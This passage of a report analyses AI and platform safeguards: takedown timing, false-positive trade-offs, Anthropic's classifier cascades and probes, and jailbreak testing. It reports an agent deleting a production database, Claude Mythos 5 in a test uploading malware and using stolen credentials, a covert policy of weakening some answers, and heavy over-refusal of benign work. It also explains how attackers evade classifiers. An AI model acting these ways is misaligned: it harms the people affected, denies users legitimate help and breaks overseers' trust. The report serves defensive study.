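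The two worked cases are affected by how many responses arrive very late. They are not affected by the averages, because Schneider and Rizoiu estimated the half-lives in those cases from the tweets themselves. In the #climatescam case, the whole benefit of removal after 24 hours comes from preventing the 14% of direct responses that would have arrived later. About three-quarters of these would arrive after the third day. If people stopped responding after three days, removal after 24 hours would prevent 7% of the posts instead of 29%.

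The evidence on late responses is mixed. Pfeffer and colleagues found that two-thirds of tweets gained at most 10% more views between the first day and the third, while about one in 20 gained more than 50%. They did not follow tweets beyond three days. On Facebook, Northeastern University reports that 83.5% of engagement came within 48 hours. About a sixth therefore came later, so a long tail of responses is more plausible there. For fast-moving posts on X, the 29% looks optimistic. The advantage of acting within minutes is much better supported, because it depends on early responses that the researchers could observe.

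### Why the estimates differ

Several estimates of what removal after roughly a day achieves range from 13% to 60%. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) covers shorter delays with another model, fitted to 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading claims during the 2020 US election.

| Source | What it counts | When removal happens | Share prevented |
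|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Rizoiu | A harmful post and all harmful posts that follow from it | Exactly 24 hours after each post | 13% and 29% |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Engagement with removed Facebook posts | Median of 21 hours | 21% |
| Edelson and colleagues | Engagement with removed Facebook posts | As it happened in 2023 | 24–30% |
| Truong and colleagues | Views of illegal posts in a simulated network | At random, with a mean of one day | About 60% |
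| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | All tweets in a burst of discussion about a false claim | Whole topic at once, after 4 hours | 56% |

The similar figures in the first three rows measure different things. The Facebook studies counted only engagement with the removed posts themselves, not the new posts they would have inspired. The closest equivalent in Schneider and Rizoiu's model is the share of direct responses that removal prevents, which is 14% for #climatescam and 19% for #americafirst. These are a little below the Facebook figures, as one would expect if Facebook posts draw responses more slowly than tweets.

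The simulation's 60% is harder to reconcile with the others. Its removals happen at random times, but this seems to explain little of the gap. With a mean delay of one day, about 4% of illegal posts are gone within an hour and 63% within a day. Putting the same spread of delays into Schneider and Rizoiu's model raises the harm reduction for #climatescam only from 29% to 33%. Most of the gap probably comes from the speed of the simulated users. They act about once a day, so a message takes days to travel through the network and removal after one day catches it early, whereas a #climatescam tweet draws half of its direct responses in under eight minutes.

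In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' model, stopping a topic after 30 minutes cuts the number of tweets by 94%. The effect is large because the platform stops the whole topic at once, including posts by people who never saw the original. Schneider and Rizoiu's model gives each new post its own 24 hours before removal. The comparison suggests that a platform gains a great deal if it can recognise all copies of a hoax as soon as it has identified one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues admit that it is generous to assume a platform could detect, fact-check and remove a whole topic so quickly, and the benefit falls sharply if it acts on only a fifth of topics.

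I would not average these numbers for planning, and a platform shouldn't either, because only the two Facebook figures start from real removals.

### Different harms have different deadlines

All of these estimates concern harm that grows as content spreads, such as harm from the hoax water notice, a faked video of a politician, or a call to attack a particular building. The deadline for stopping such harm depends on how viral the content is and how fast the platform spreads it. On X or Facebook, a check that acts within minutes prevents far more harm than one that acts the next day. Takedown evidence is a good guide to these harms whether a person or an AI model wrote the post, because readers respond to the post either way.

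AI makes it easy to write many versions of the same hoax. If someone posts 500 versions, each starts its own chain. With the #climatescam figures, removing every post after one minute would still leave about 600 posts. A check that stopped the model from writing the versions would leave none.

For other harms, a content check can do nothing once the answer is delivered. If a chatbot gives someone workable instructions for a nerve agent, the instructions can do harm without spreading any further. In Schneider and Rizoiu's terms, n∗ is zero, and the formula then gives a harm reduction of zero for any removal after delivery. The check must act before the useful part of the answer reaches the user. *Remove or Reduce*, which asks whether social media platforms should remove posts or merely show them to fewer people, similarly separates content that is harmful even in small doses from other harmful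 content.

After receiving the instructions, the user still has to obtain materials and make the weapon. In that time the developer might detect the conversation, close the account and alert the authorities. That could prevent deaths by stopping the person, but nobody can take the instructions back. Takedown studies don't help here, because a single person with a nerve agent recipe may be enough for an attack.

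A check on an agent's action must finish before the action runs. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, along with its backups, using a single command to the company's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours. Because the deletion took nine seconds, even a reviewer who responded within a minute would have been too late.

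Not every action is this urgent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sorts actions into reversible, compensable, pausable and irreversible ones, and argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. An agent that edits a file on the user's own computer can usually restore the old version. If it has published the file, restoring the local copy does not remove the copies other people have downloaded. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking before the action because wrongly refusing an action is recoverable, while wrongly permitting one may not be.

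Some actions also have effects that spread. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install Python software. The model had been wrongly told that it was in a simulation without internet access. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, which is very fast by social media standards, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials it took from that system to get further into the company's systems.

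The evidence on takedowns applies to part of this case. Removing the package after an hour prevented later downloads, as removing a post prevents later views, but it did not undo the theft of credentials. Reviewing records afterwards took even longer. Anthropic found this incident and two others in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the earliest dated from April.

Finally, some harms build up over weeks, so a check that takes a day can still prevent most of the damage. One message to a lonely pensioner may look innocent, and so may one political comment from an invented local resident. The harm comes from a hundred such messages, or from forty invented residents who all agree. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations, surveillance and fraud.

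Evidence about takedowns helps only with the individual posts in such a campaign. A platform could remove every post within an hour and score well on prevented dissemination while the operators kept their accounts, their followers and the trust of the people they wrote to.

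## Setting a limit on false positives

A check that stops a chatbot from giving out nerve agent instructions has to run on every request, and almost all requests are harmless. The operator therefore has to decide how many false positives to accept.

### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

Suppose people have 10 million exchanges with a chatbot, and 100 of them are harmful. A check catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others. It therefore catches 90 harmful exchanges and flags about 5,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 90 in 5,090, or 1.8%. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reviewing them all takes about 424 hours.

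The next table keeps the same check and changes only the base rate.

| Harmful exchanges in 10 million | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,995 | 64% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 4,950 | 95% |

Half of the flags are correct when about one exchange in 1,800 is harmful. If harm is rarer than that, most flags are mistakes. The same classifier could therefore be accurate enough for acting on posts that readers have already reported, where harm is common, but far too inaccurate for banning people over what they type into a chatbot.

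The operator can also move the threshold. Here the base rate stays at 100 in 10 million, and the three settings are again illustrative.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 500 | 12% |
| Medium | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Low | 97 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches 20 more harmful exchanges and flags 4,500 more harmless ones, or 225 for each extra catch. Moving from medium to low catches only seven more and adds about 6,400 false flags for each. Catching the last few harmful exchanges produces so many false flags because those exchanges look the most like ordinary ones.

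At the medium threshold, the check flags one harmless exchange in 2,000, so someone who sends 20 requests a day would hit a false positive about once every 100 days. That overall rate may sound tolerable even when the rate is much higher for some users, because false positives tend to fall on people whose work resembles the harm. If 4,000 of the 5,000 false flags came from 8,000 exchanges with virologists, the overall rate would still be 0.05%, but the check would flag half of the virologists' exchanges and 0.01% of everyone else's.

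### What a mistake costs the person flagged

A refusal usually does little harm, because the user can reword the request, look elsewhere or do without. It does more harm when the user is in a hurry, such as a water company that discovers contamination at midnight and needs a notice by morning, or when the request comes from an app whose developer has not planned for refusals.

A false positive does even less harm if a weaker model answers the blocked question, provided that model is good at the task. On *GPQA Diamond*, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two models together scored 93% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Claude Fable 5's classifiers had blocked. The score was 56% when the testing company Vals AI counted every blocked question as a failure, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

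However, fallback only prevents harm if the weaker model can't do the harmful task. It makes sense for requests to find obscure software vulnerabilities, which require a very capable model. It wouldn't prevent the hoax water notice, because an older model can write one just as well.

When a platform deletes a post, its author loses an audience. The platform may restore the post on appeal, but most engagement on Facebook comes within hours, so a genuine water notice that reappears two days later is of little use. Suspending an account can do much more harm, especially if the same company provides the person's email, photo storage and phone service. Reporting someone to the police is worse still, and the company can't undo the consequences once an investigation has begun.

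The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes two fathers whose accounts Google disabled and whom it reported. In February 2021 Mark, a father in San Francisco, photographed his son's swollen genitals to keep track of an infection. A nurse asked the family to send photos before a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier built to detect previously unknown images of child abuse flagged them. Google disabled his account two days after he took them. Under Google's procedure, a person reviews flagged photos, and US law requires the company to report any abuse material it finds to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

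Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. Google also ran his phone service, so he lost his phone number and could not receive the security codes for his other accounts. The police obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but could not reach Mark to tell him, because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent the police report to Google, which still refused to restore the account.

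The same thing happened a day later to Cassio, a father in Houston who was buying a house. The police cleared him too, after he showed a detective his messages with the paediatrician, but he didn't get his account back either.

Google stood by both decisions. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos, and that a further search of his account had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer watch the video but thought it showed his wife and son one morning. The digital rights group EFF objects that Google employees went through his whole collection of family photos.

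A higher threshold would probably not have helped either father. The reporter saw Mark's photos and thought the decision to flag them was understandable. Mark's exchange with the doctor showed his innocence, but neither the classifier nor the reviewer could detect that exchange from the picture. The law left Google little choice about reporting what its reviewers believed to be abuse, but Google itself chose to keep the accounts closed after the police had cleared both men.

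Nobody outside Google knows how common such cases are. In 2021 the company made over 600,000 reports of child abuse material and disabled more than 270,000 accounts. If one in a thousand of those accounts belonged to someone like Mark, that would be 270 people, few of whom would want to talk about it publicly. Counting successful appeals would miss some of them. Google rejected Mark's appeal, so his case would count as a correct decision.

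### How Anthropic tuned the checks on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with checks it had deliberately set to flag many harmless requests. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer checks, and only a small group of approved organisations could use it. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice.

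Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests that really were harmful, and it counts sessions, which can each contain many requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. If every session had 20 requests and flags fell on requests at random, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging about 0.26% of requests. Flags probably cluster, though, with one user triggering several in a row.

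Anthropic accepted so many mistakes partly because harmful and beneficial requests in these fields can be identical. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also argues that capable attackers know about this overlap and disguise their work as ordinary research.

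Another reason was that making the very broad classifiers more precise would have delayed Fable 5's June release by weeks or months. A biologist whose questions all went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than if Anthropic had delayed the release, apart from the irritation of interrupted work, while a historian or an accountant got the better model straight away. This argument weakens the longer the broad classifiers stay in place.

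The last reason was protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's checks. Anthropic sets its classifiers to also block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour. If the classifier blocks only clearly dangerous requests, a jailbreak that gets slightly past it produces something dangerous. With a wide margin of safer requests also blocked, the same jailbreak may only reach something within the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

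According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that the model rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post, and the security researcher Matt Suiche said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the checks. These were mistakes by Anthropic's own standard, since its later description of the cybersecurity classifiers lists secure coding, debugging and security education as benign uses that they are not supposed to block. Anthropic puts tasks such as testing encryption protocols in a low-risk group, and says it deliberately blocks a large fraction of those requests.

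#### The hidden restriction

For one kind of request, Fable 5 at first did not tell users that a check had intervened. If someone asked for help building frontier language models, such as designing training infrastructure, the model still answered, but less well than it could. The original system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed methods of weakening the answers that included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

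Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker protections. But many researchers were furious, including some who usually support the company's safety work. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "anti-science", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research.

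The company apologised the day after launch and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, these requests, like the others, now fall back openly to an Opus model.

The 0.03% figure greatly understates the harm from hidden false positives. A researcher whom the check has wrongly flagged knows to reword the question or try another model if the fallback is visible, but might spend a week following bad advice if it is hidden. Hidden fallbacks also leave every other researcher, including the many whose requests the check never flagged, wondering whether a poor answer is an ordinary mistake or a restriction.

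#### What independent testers could measure

Outside organisations testing Fable 5 triggered its safety checks much more often than Anthropic's 5% suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model fell back in roughly 8% of tasks in the main index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, and refused about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer-based work. Vals AI found that it refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because benchmarks contain far more difficult science than ordinary conversations do, so the same classifiers flag a larger share of benchmark tasks.

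The testers had to either count Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's, which mixes two models' results, or count every blocked question as a failure, which measures the classifiers as much as the model. Answers in Anthropic's coding tool didn't show which model had written them, so testers had to search separate logs to find out. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days. Buyers and policymakers who rely on independent tests therefore had less evidence about the model.

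#### Wider blocking in July, narrower in August

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's checks. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

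Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

According to the company, the original miss gave attackers nothing new, because several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Customers still lost access to the model for 19 days as a result of the miss. A false negative can therefore hurt an operator through the reaction of governments and the public, which may be out of proportion to the direct harm. This gives companies a reason to block more than they would if they considered only misuse.

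By contrast, Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards after launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the company had blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and that the excessive blocking became a running joke. Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that biology-related fallbacks, in which a request is sent to a weaker model, had dropped by about 85% in its tests.

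People asking about lab results, symptoms or biology homework should benefit most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, now the newer Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Raising the threshold alone would have let more harmful requests through. Retraining can reduce false positives without doing so, because it can make the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it confirmed that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. But the 85% figure measures fallbacks, not mistakes, so it can't show whether the classifier now misses slightly more harmful requests than before.

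### What platforms' deletions show

Social media platforms have faced the same choice for longer, and have usually responded by deleting content. For The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), researchers collected nearly 1.3 million comments from 60 large media and political pages and channels on Facebook and YouTube in France, Germany and Sweden. They checked each platform every eight to ten minutes for two weeks in the summer of 2023 and found that 43,497 comments (3.4%) disappeared. Legal experts then read a sample of up to 1,000 deleted comments for each platform in each country.

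The share of deleted comments that were legal ranged from 87.5% on French YouTube channels to 99.7% on German Facebook pages. These figures do not measure how often the platforms were wrong. The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the comment's author had deleted a comment, and authors often delete their own because of a typo or second thoughts. Platforms also forbid much legal content. On Swedish Facebook pages, for example, 29.5% of the deleted comments were spam, which the study counted as legal.

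The more troubling deletions were of what the researchers called general expressions of opinion, comments that neither attacked anyone nor advertised anything. These made up between 56% and 83% of deleted comments. One was a Swedish woman's complaint about having to give birth without anaesthetic. It is hard to see which rule that would break, but she may have removed it herself because she decided it was too personal.

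The Future of Free Speech suggests that removing too much legal content may be a bigger problem than leaving up illegal content. The study can't support that comparison, because its legal experts read only comments that had disappeared, not those that stayed up. It does show that the missing comments can't be described simply as illegal.

The study also gives a rare estimate of base rates on social media. Truong and colleagues multiplied the share of comments that disappeared by the share of those that were illegal. Their estimates ranged from 0.002% of all comments on German Facebook pages to 0.9% on French YouTube channels. The illustrative check from the start of this section would have a precision of about 3% at the first rate and 94% at the second. The real base rates could be higher because the calculation leaves out illegal comments that stayed up, although Truong and colleagues treat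 their estimates as an upper limit.

#### Meta's change of January 2025

Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announcing two changes to the company's automated enforcement on 7 January 2025. Filters would look for illegal content and serious violations, while Meta would act on less serious violations only after someone reported a post. The filters would also need "much higher confidence" before taking anything down. The first change limits checks for less serious violations to reported posts, among which harmful posts are more common, and the second raises the threshold for removal. Both should increase precision and let more harmful posts through.

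Enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half in the first quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). By the next quarter the reduction was more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The digital rights group SMEX argues that the number fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. The objection is fair, because a platform can make fewer mistakes without becoming more accurate. If it goes from 1,000 removals with 100 mistakes to 500 removals with 50 mistakes, 10% of its removals are still wrong.

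Precision is a better measure for this purpose, and Meta began to publish it later that year. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on the two platforms. If people produced 100 billion posts and comments in a quarter, 0.1% would be 100 million mistakes. Without a precision figure from before January 2025, nobody outside the company can tell how much more accurate its removals became.

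Meta said that the prevalence of harmful content stayed largely unchanged for most problem areas. But violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, which also reports an increase in bullying and harassment. Meta attributed the rise in violent content partly to its attempt to make fewer enforcement mistakes and partly to more people sharing such content.

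Later figures are less useful for judging the change. The prevalence of violent content rose again in the third quarter of 2025, but Meta attributed that largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. The evidence from early 2025 suggests that the change prevented many wrong removals but modestly increased exposure to harmful posts. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to see a violent video than to have a harmless post removed.

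### Choosing a threshold from the cost of each mistake

An operator can make this comparison explicit. It first chooses the response to a flag, because the response largely determines what a false positive costs. It then estimates that cost, C, and the harm done by one missed item, H. If the classifier can estimate the probability p that an item is harmful, the operator should flag the item when the expected harm of letting it pass exceeds the expected cost of a false positive:

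p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a missed harmful exchange does $100,000 of damage on average. A fallback that wastes a few minutes costs a harmless user $1, and a mistaken ban costs them $1,000. The operator should then use the fallback whenever the probability of harm is above 0.001%, but ban someone only when it is above about 1%.

Many classifiers' scores are not reliable probabilities. For these classifiers, the operator can test several thresholds on labelled examples, measure both kinds of mistake at each one, and add up the costs. The table shows the results for the three thresholds used earlier, assuming that 100 in 10 million exchanges are harmful and that either response prevents all the harm from an exchange the check catches.

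| Threshold | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges flagged | Total cost with fallback | Total cost with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| High | 30 | 500 | $3.0 million | $3.5 million |
| Medium | 10 | 5,000 | $1.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Low | 3 | 50,000 | $0.35 million | $50.3 million |

The low threshold is the best choice for fallback and by far the worst for bans, where it is five times as bad as having no check. An operator can therefore use one classifier with several thresholds. The operator might send a request to a weaker model if its score is moderately suspicious, have a person review the account if the score is much higher, and ban the account only if the reviewer decides to.

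The total number of false positives does not show whose harmless requests are being flagged, so the operator also needs a limit for the groups that the check flags most. For example, it could allow the check to flag at most 2% of harmless requests from nurses or security engineers, whatever the overall rate. If no threshold meets that limit and still catches enough harm, the operator needs better information about who is asking. Anthropic's trusted access programmes for biology and cybersecurity take this approach by removing some of the checks for approved users.

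The base rate is usually uncertain, so it helps to repeat the calculation with other values. If only ten exchanges in 10 million were harmful, each extra catch would bring ten times as many false flags. In this example, the low threshold would still be best for fallback and the high threshold for bans, but bans at the high threshold would save only $0.2 million compared with no check. With five harmful exchanges, bans would cost more than they saved even at the high threshold.

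If one missed request could contribute to thousands of deaths, H is so large that, under the formula, almost anything related to the subject should be flagged, which few users would accept. Anthropic did roughly this with biology in June. The estimate of C then needs more care, because it has to include slower medical research and users who leave for a model with no checks. An attacker can also switch to an unchecked model, and if that model is just as capable, blocking the request prevents less harm than the value used for H.

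After launch, the operator can measure precision by having people label a random sample of flagged items. Misses are much harder to measure. At the medium threshold, the ten harmful exchanges the check missed are among almost 10 million unflagged ones, so reviewers would have to read about a million to find one. Developers therefore estimate recall largely from harmful prompts that they or hired testers write, and real attackers may write different ones. The operator also needs to keep measuring false positives, which can increase even when the threshold stays the same. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives on Meta's platforms.

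## Placing checks while the model is answering

A check can stop a chatbot from giving out nerve agent instructions, or a coding agent from deleting a database, only if it finishes before the model sends the answer or takes the action. The developer can check the prompt, the model's internal activations, the answer as it streams, or the prompt and answer together. These options differ in how long the user waits, how much computing they need and which harmful exchanges they miss.

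### What each check costs and misses

A small classifier can check the prompt while the main model reads it, so the check need not slow the user down. It can still take a lot of computing, because users paste in long documents and code, and prompts make up the vast majority of what a model processes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared prompt classifiers of several sizes in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. The smallest added about 0.6% to the computing the protected model needed, and a much larger, more accurate one added about 25%.

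A prompt check misses requests that look harmless but lead to a harmful answer. It also blocks some requests that the model would have refused or answered safely.

A probe on the model's activations adds only 0.1% to the model's compute in the same comparison, though this figure is illustrative because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret. The better of two such probes was about as accurate as a separate classifier that adds 2%, and it adds no delay. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, which added about 4% and slightly outperformed the separate classifier that added 25%. However, nobody had yet attacked the probes or the retrained layer directly, and the researchers warn that they might do worse against someone who did. A developer also has to train a new probe for every model, since activation patterns differ between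 models.

A check on the streamed answer alone can ignore an alarming prompt that the model handled well, but it misses answers that are harmful only in light of the question. A separate classifier always runs at least one step behind the model, because it can only score words the model has already generated.

A check on the whole exchange catches more of those, but it has to process the question as well as the answer. To avoid reprocessing the question each time, the operator stores the classifier's computations on it and reuses them for each new stretch of the answer.

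### Showing the answer at once or holding it back

Suppose a chatbot writes a 600-token answer at 60 tokens a second. The user can start reading immediately if the operator streams the answer, but must wait at least ten seconds if the operator holds it back until a check has processed all of it.

Streaming is riskier when the start of an answer is enough to cause harm. The hoax water notice is only a few sentences long, and the first may be all the hoaxer needs. A laboratory procedure can run to several pages, so if a check stops the answer on the first page, the user is still missing most of the procedure.

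Harmful text can get past even a good classifier if the software around it reacts too slowly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which one attacker seemed to have beaten Anthropic's checks completely. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, reach the user after the flag.

Test results can also hide late detection. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with other classifiers on recorded attacks, and counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even near the end of the answer. They acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

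OpenAI streams answers but pauses the stream for a second check when a classifier on the model's activations finds something suspicious. It introduced this with two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Only suspicious answers are delayed, so if the second check took two seconds and ran on 5% of answers, the average delay would be a tenth of a second. But the pause helps only if the classifier flags the answer before the harmful part appears on the screen.

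In some cases OpenAI lets the answer continue while a slower model reviews it in the background. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that this keeps the product fast while letting the company intervene if it detects something unsafe. The user may have read the unsafe part by then, so this suits cases where a few seconds' exposure is acceptable.

Developers can more easily hold back images and videos until they are checked, because users already have to wait for a usable picture or clip and the check adds only a little to that wait. Generating video also takes a lot of computing, so stopping a forbidden clip early saves the developer money. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* says that for image generation and its video model Sora 2, the company checked outputs step by step and blocked unsafe ones as they formed. Checking this thoroughly takes a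 lot of computing. In some launches, the company used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues' 2025 system has one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Both learn from examples that a language model writes to fit a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. The constitution for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. To cover a new danger, the developer changes the list and generates new examples.

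The answer classifier produces a score after every token. It estimates from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the stream when the score passes the threshold.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computing. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, an increase too small to rule out chance.

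Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier prototype in search of a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. None of them found one. On a sample of their prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time when the model relied on its training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The answer classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt classifier. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

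In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack an improved version for a week. Nobody got answers to all eight forbidden questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that attacking the demonstration was easier than attacking a real deployment, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer contained enough detail. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated persistent attackers and fixed the weakness.

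### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that attackers could evade checks that read only one side of a conversation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with their exchange classifier, which reads both sides. It needed 50% more computing than the older pair because a larger model now read the answers. The rest of their work mostly aimed to reduce the amount of computing needed.

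#### Why a cascade can flag so much at first

A cascade uses a cheap classifier to screen every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a better, more expensive classifier. If f is the share of exchanges that the first stage sends on, then:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Suppose the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. In the team's first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third of a unit and passed about 10% of traffic to the second, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, 77% of it from the first stage. Replacing the first stage with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, reduces the total to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

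The first stage can flag many harmless exchanges because it sends them to the second stage instead of refusing them. In a month of tests on real traffic, the final system sent 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage but flagged only 0.05% for refusal, or one in 110 of those sent on. If the first-stage probe had made the final decision at the same threshold, it would have refused one exchange in 18. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the second stage to a manager who takes over a difficult case.

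The developer can therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch nearly all harmful exchanges. The second classifier's task is then easier, because harm is more common among the exchanges it receives. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and the first stage catches 95% of the harmful ones while sending on 5.5% of all traffic. About one in 5,800 exchanges reaching the second stage is then harmful, which is about 17 times the original rate.

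In a two-stage cascade, the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the first one flags, so a harmful exchange gets through if either misses it. If the first catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the cascade catches only 85.5%. An attacker can also target the weaker first classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker leads it to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the stronger classifier never reads the prompt.

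#### How the probe works

At each token, the probe turns the model's activations into one number:

z = W·ψ + b

Here ψ is the list of activations at that token, taken from every layer of the model. W contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Training sets W and b. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. A standard function then converts the sum into a probability of harm:

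p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives 50%, a z of 2 gives 88%, and a z of −4 gives about 2%.

A single odd word can produce a high score in a harmless answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged z over the latest 16 tokens:

average z = (z for this token + z for the 15 tokens before it) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −4, the unsmoothed probe gives a probability of over 99.9% at the high-scoring token. The average score is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 4%. Harmful content has to score highly over a longer stretch to push the average above zero.

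In operation, the system instead uses a running average that mixes each new score with the previous average, so it stores only one number between tokens rather than the last 16 scores.

Training is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns harmful. If training gave every token equal importance, the probe would learn to score that paragraph at about 50%, because the paragraph appears under both labels. The researchers instead weighted each token in proportion to e^(average z), so a token with an average of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless and react when the harmful part begins. Training also heavily penalizes the probe for being confidently wrong about a harmless exchange. This is appropriate because one flag can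 end the answer.

On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but it needed all of the answering model's layers to do so. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything by itself.

#### Combining the two scores

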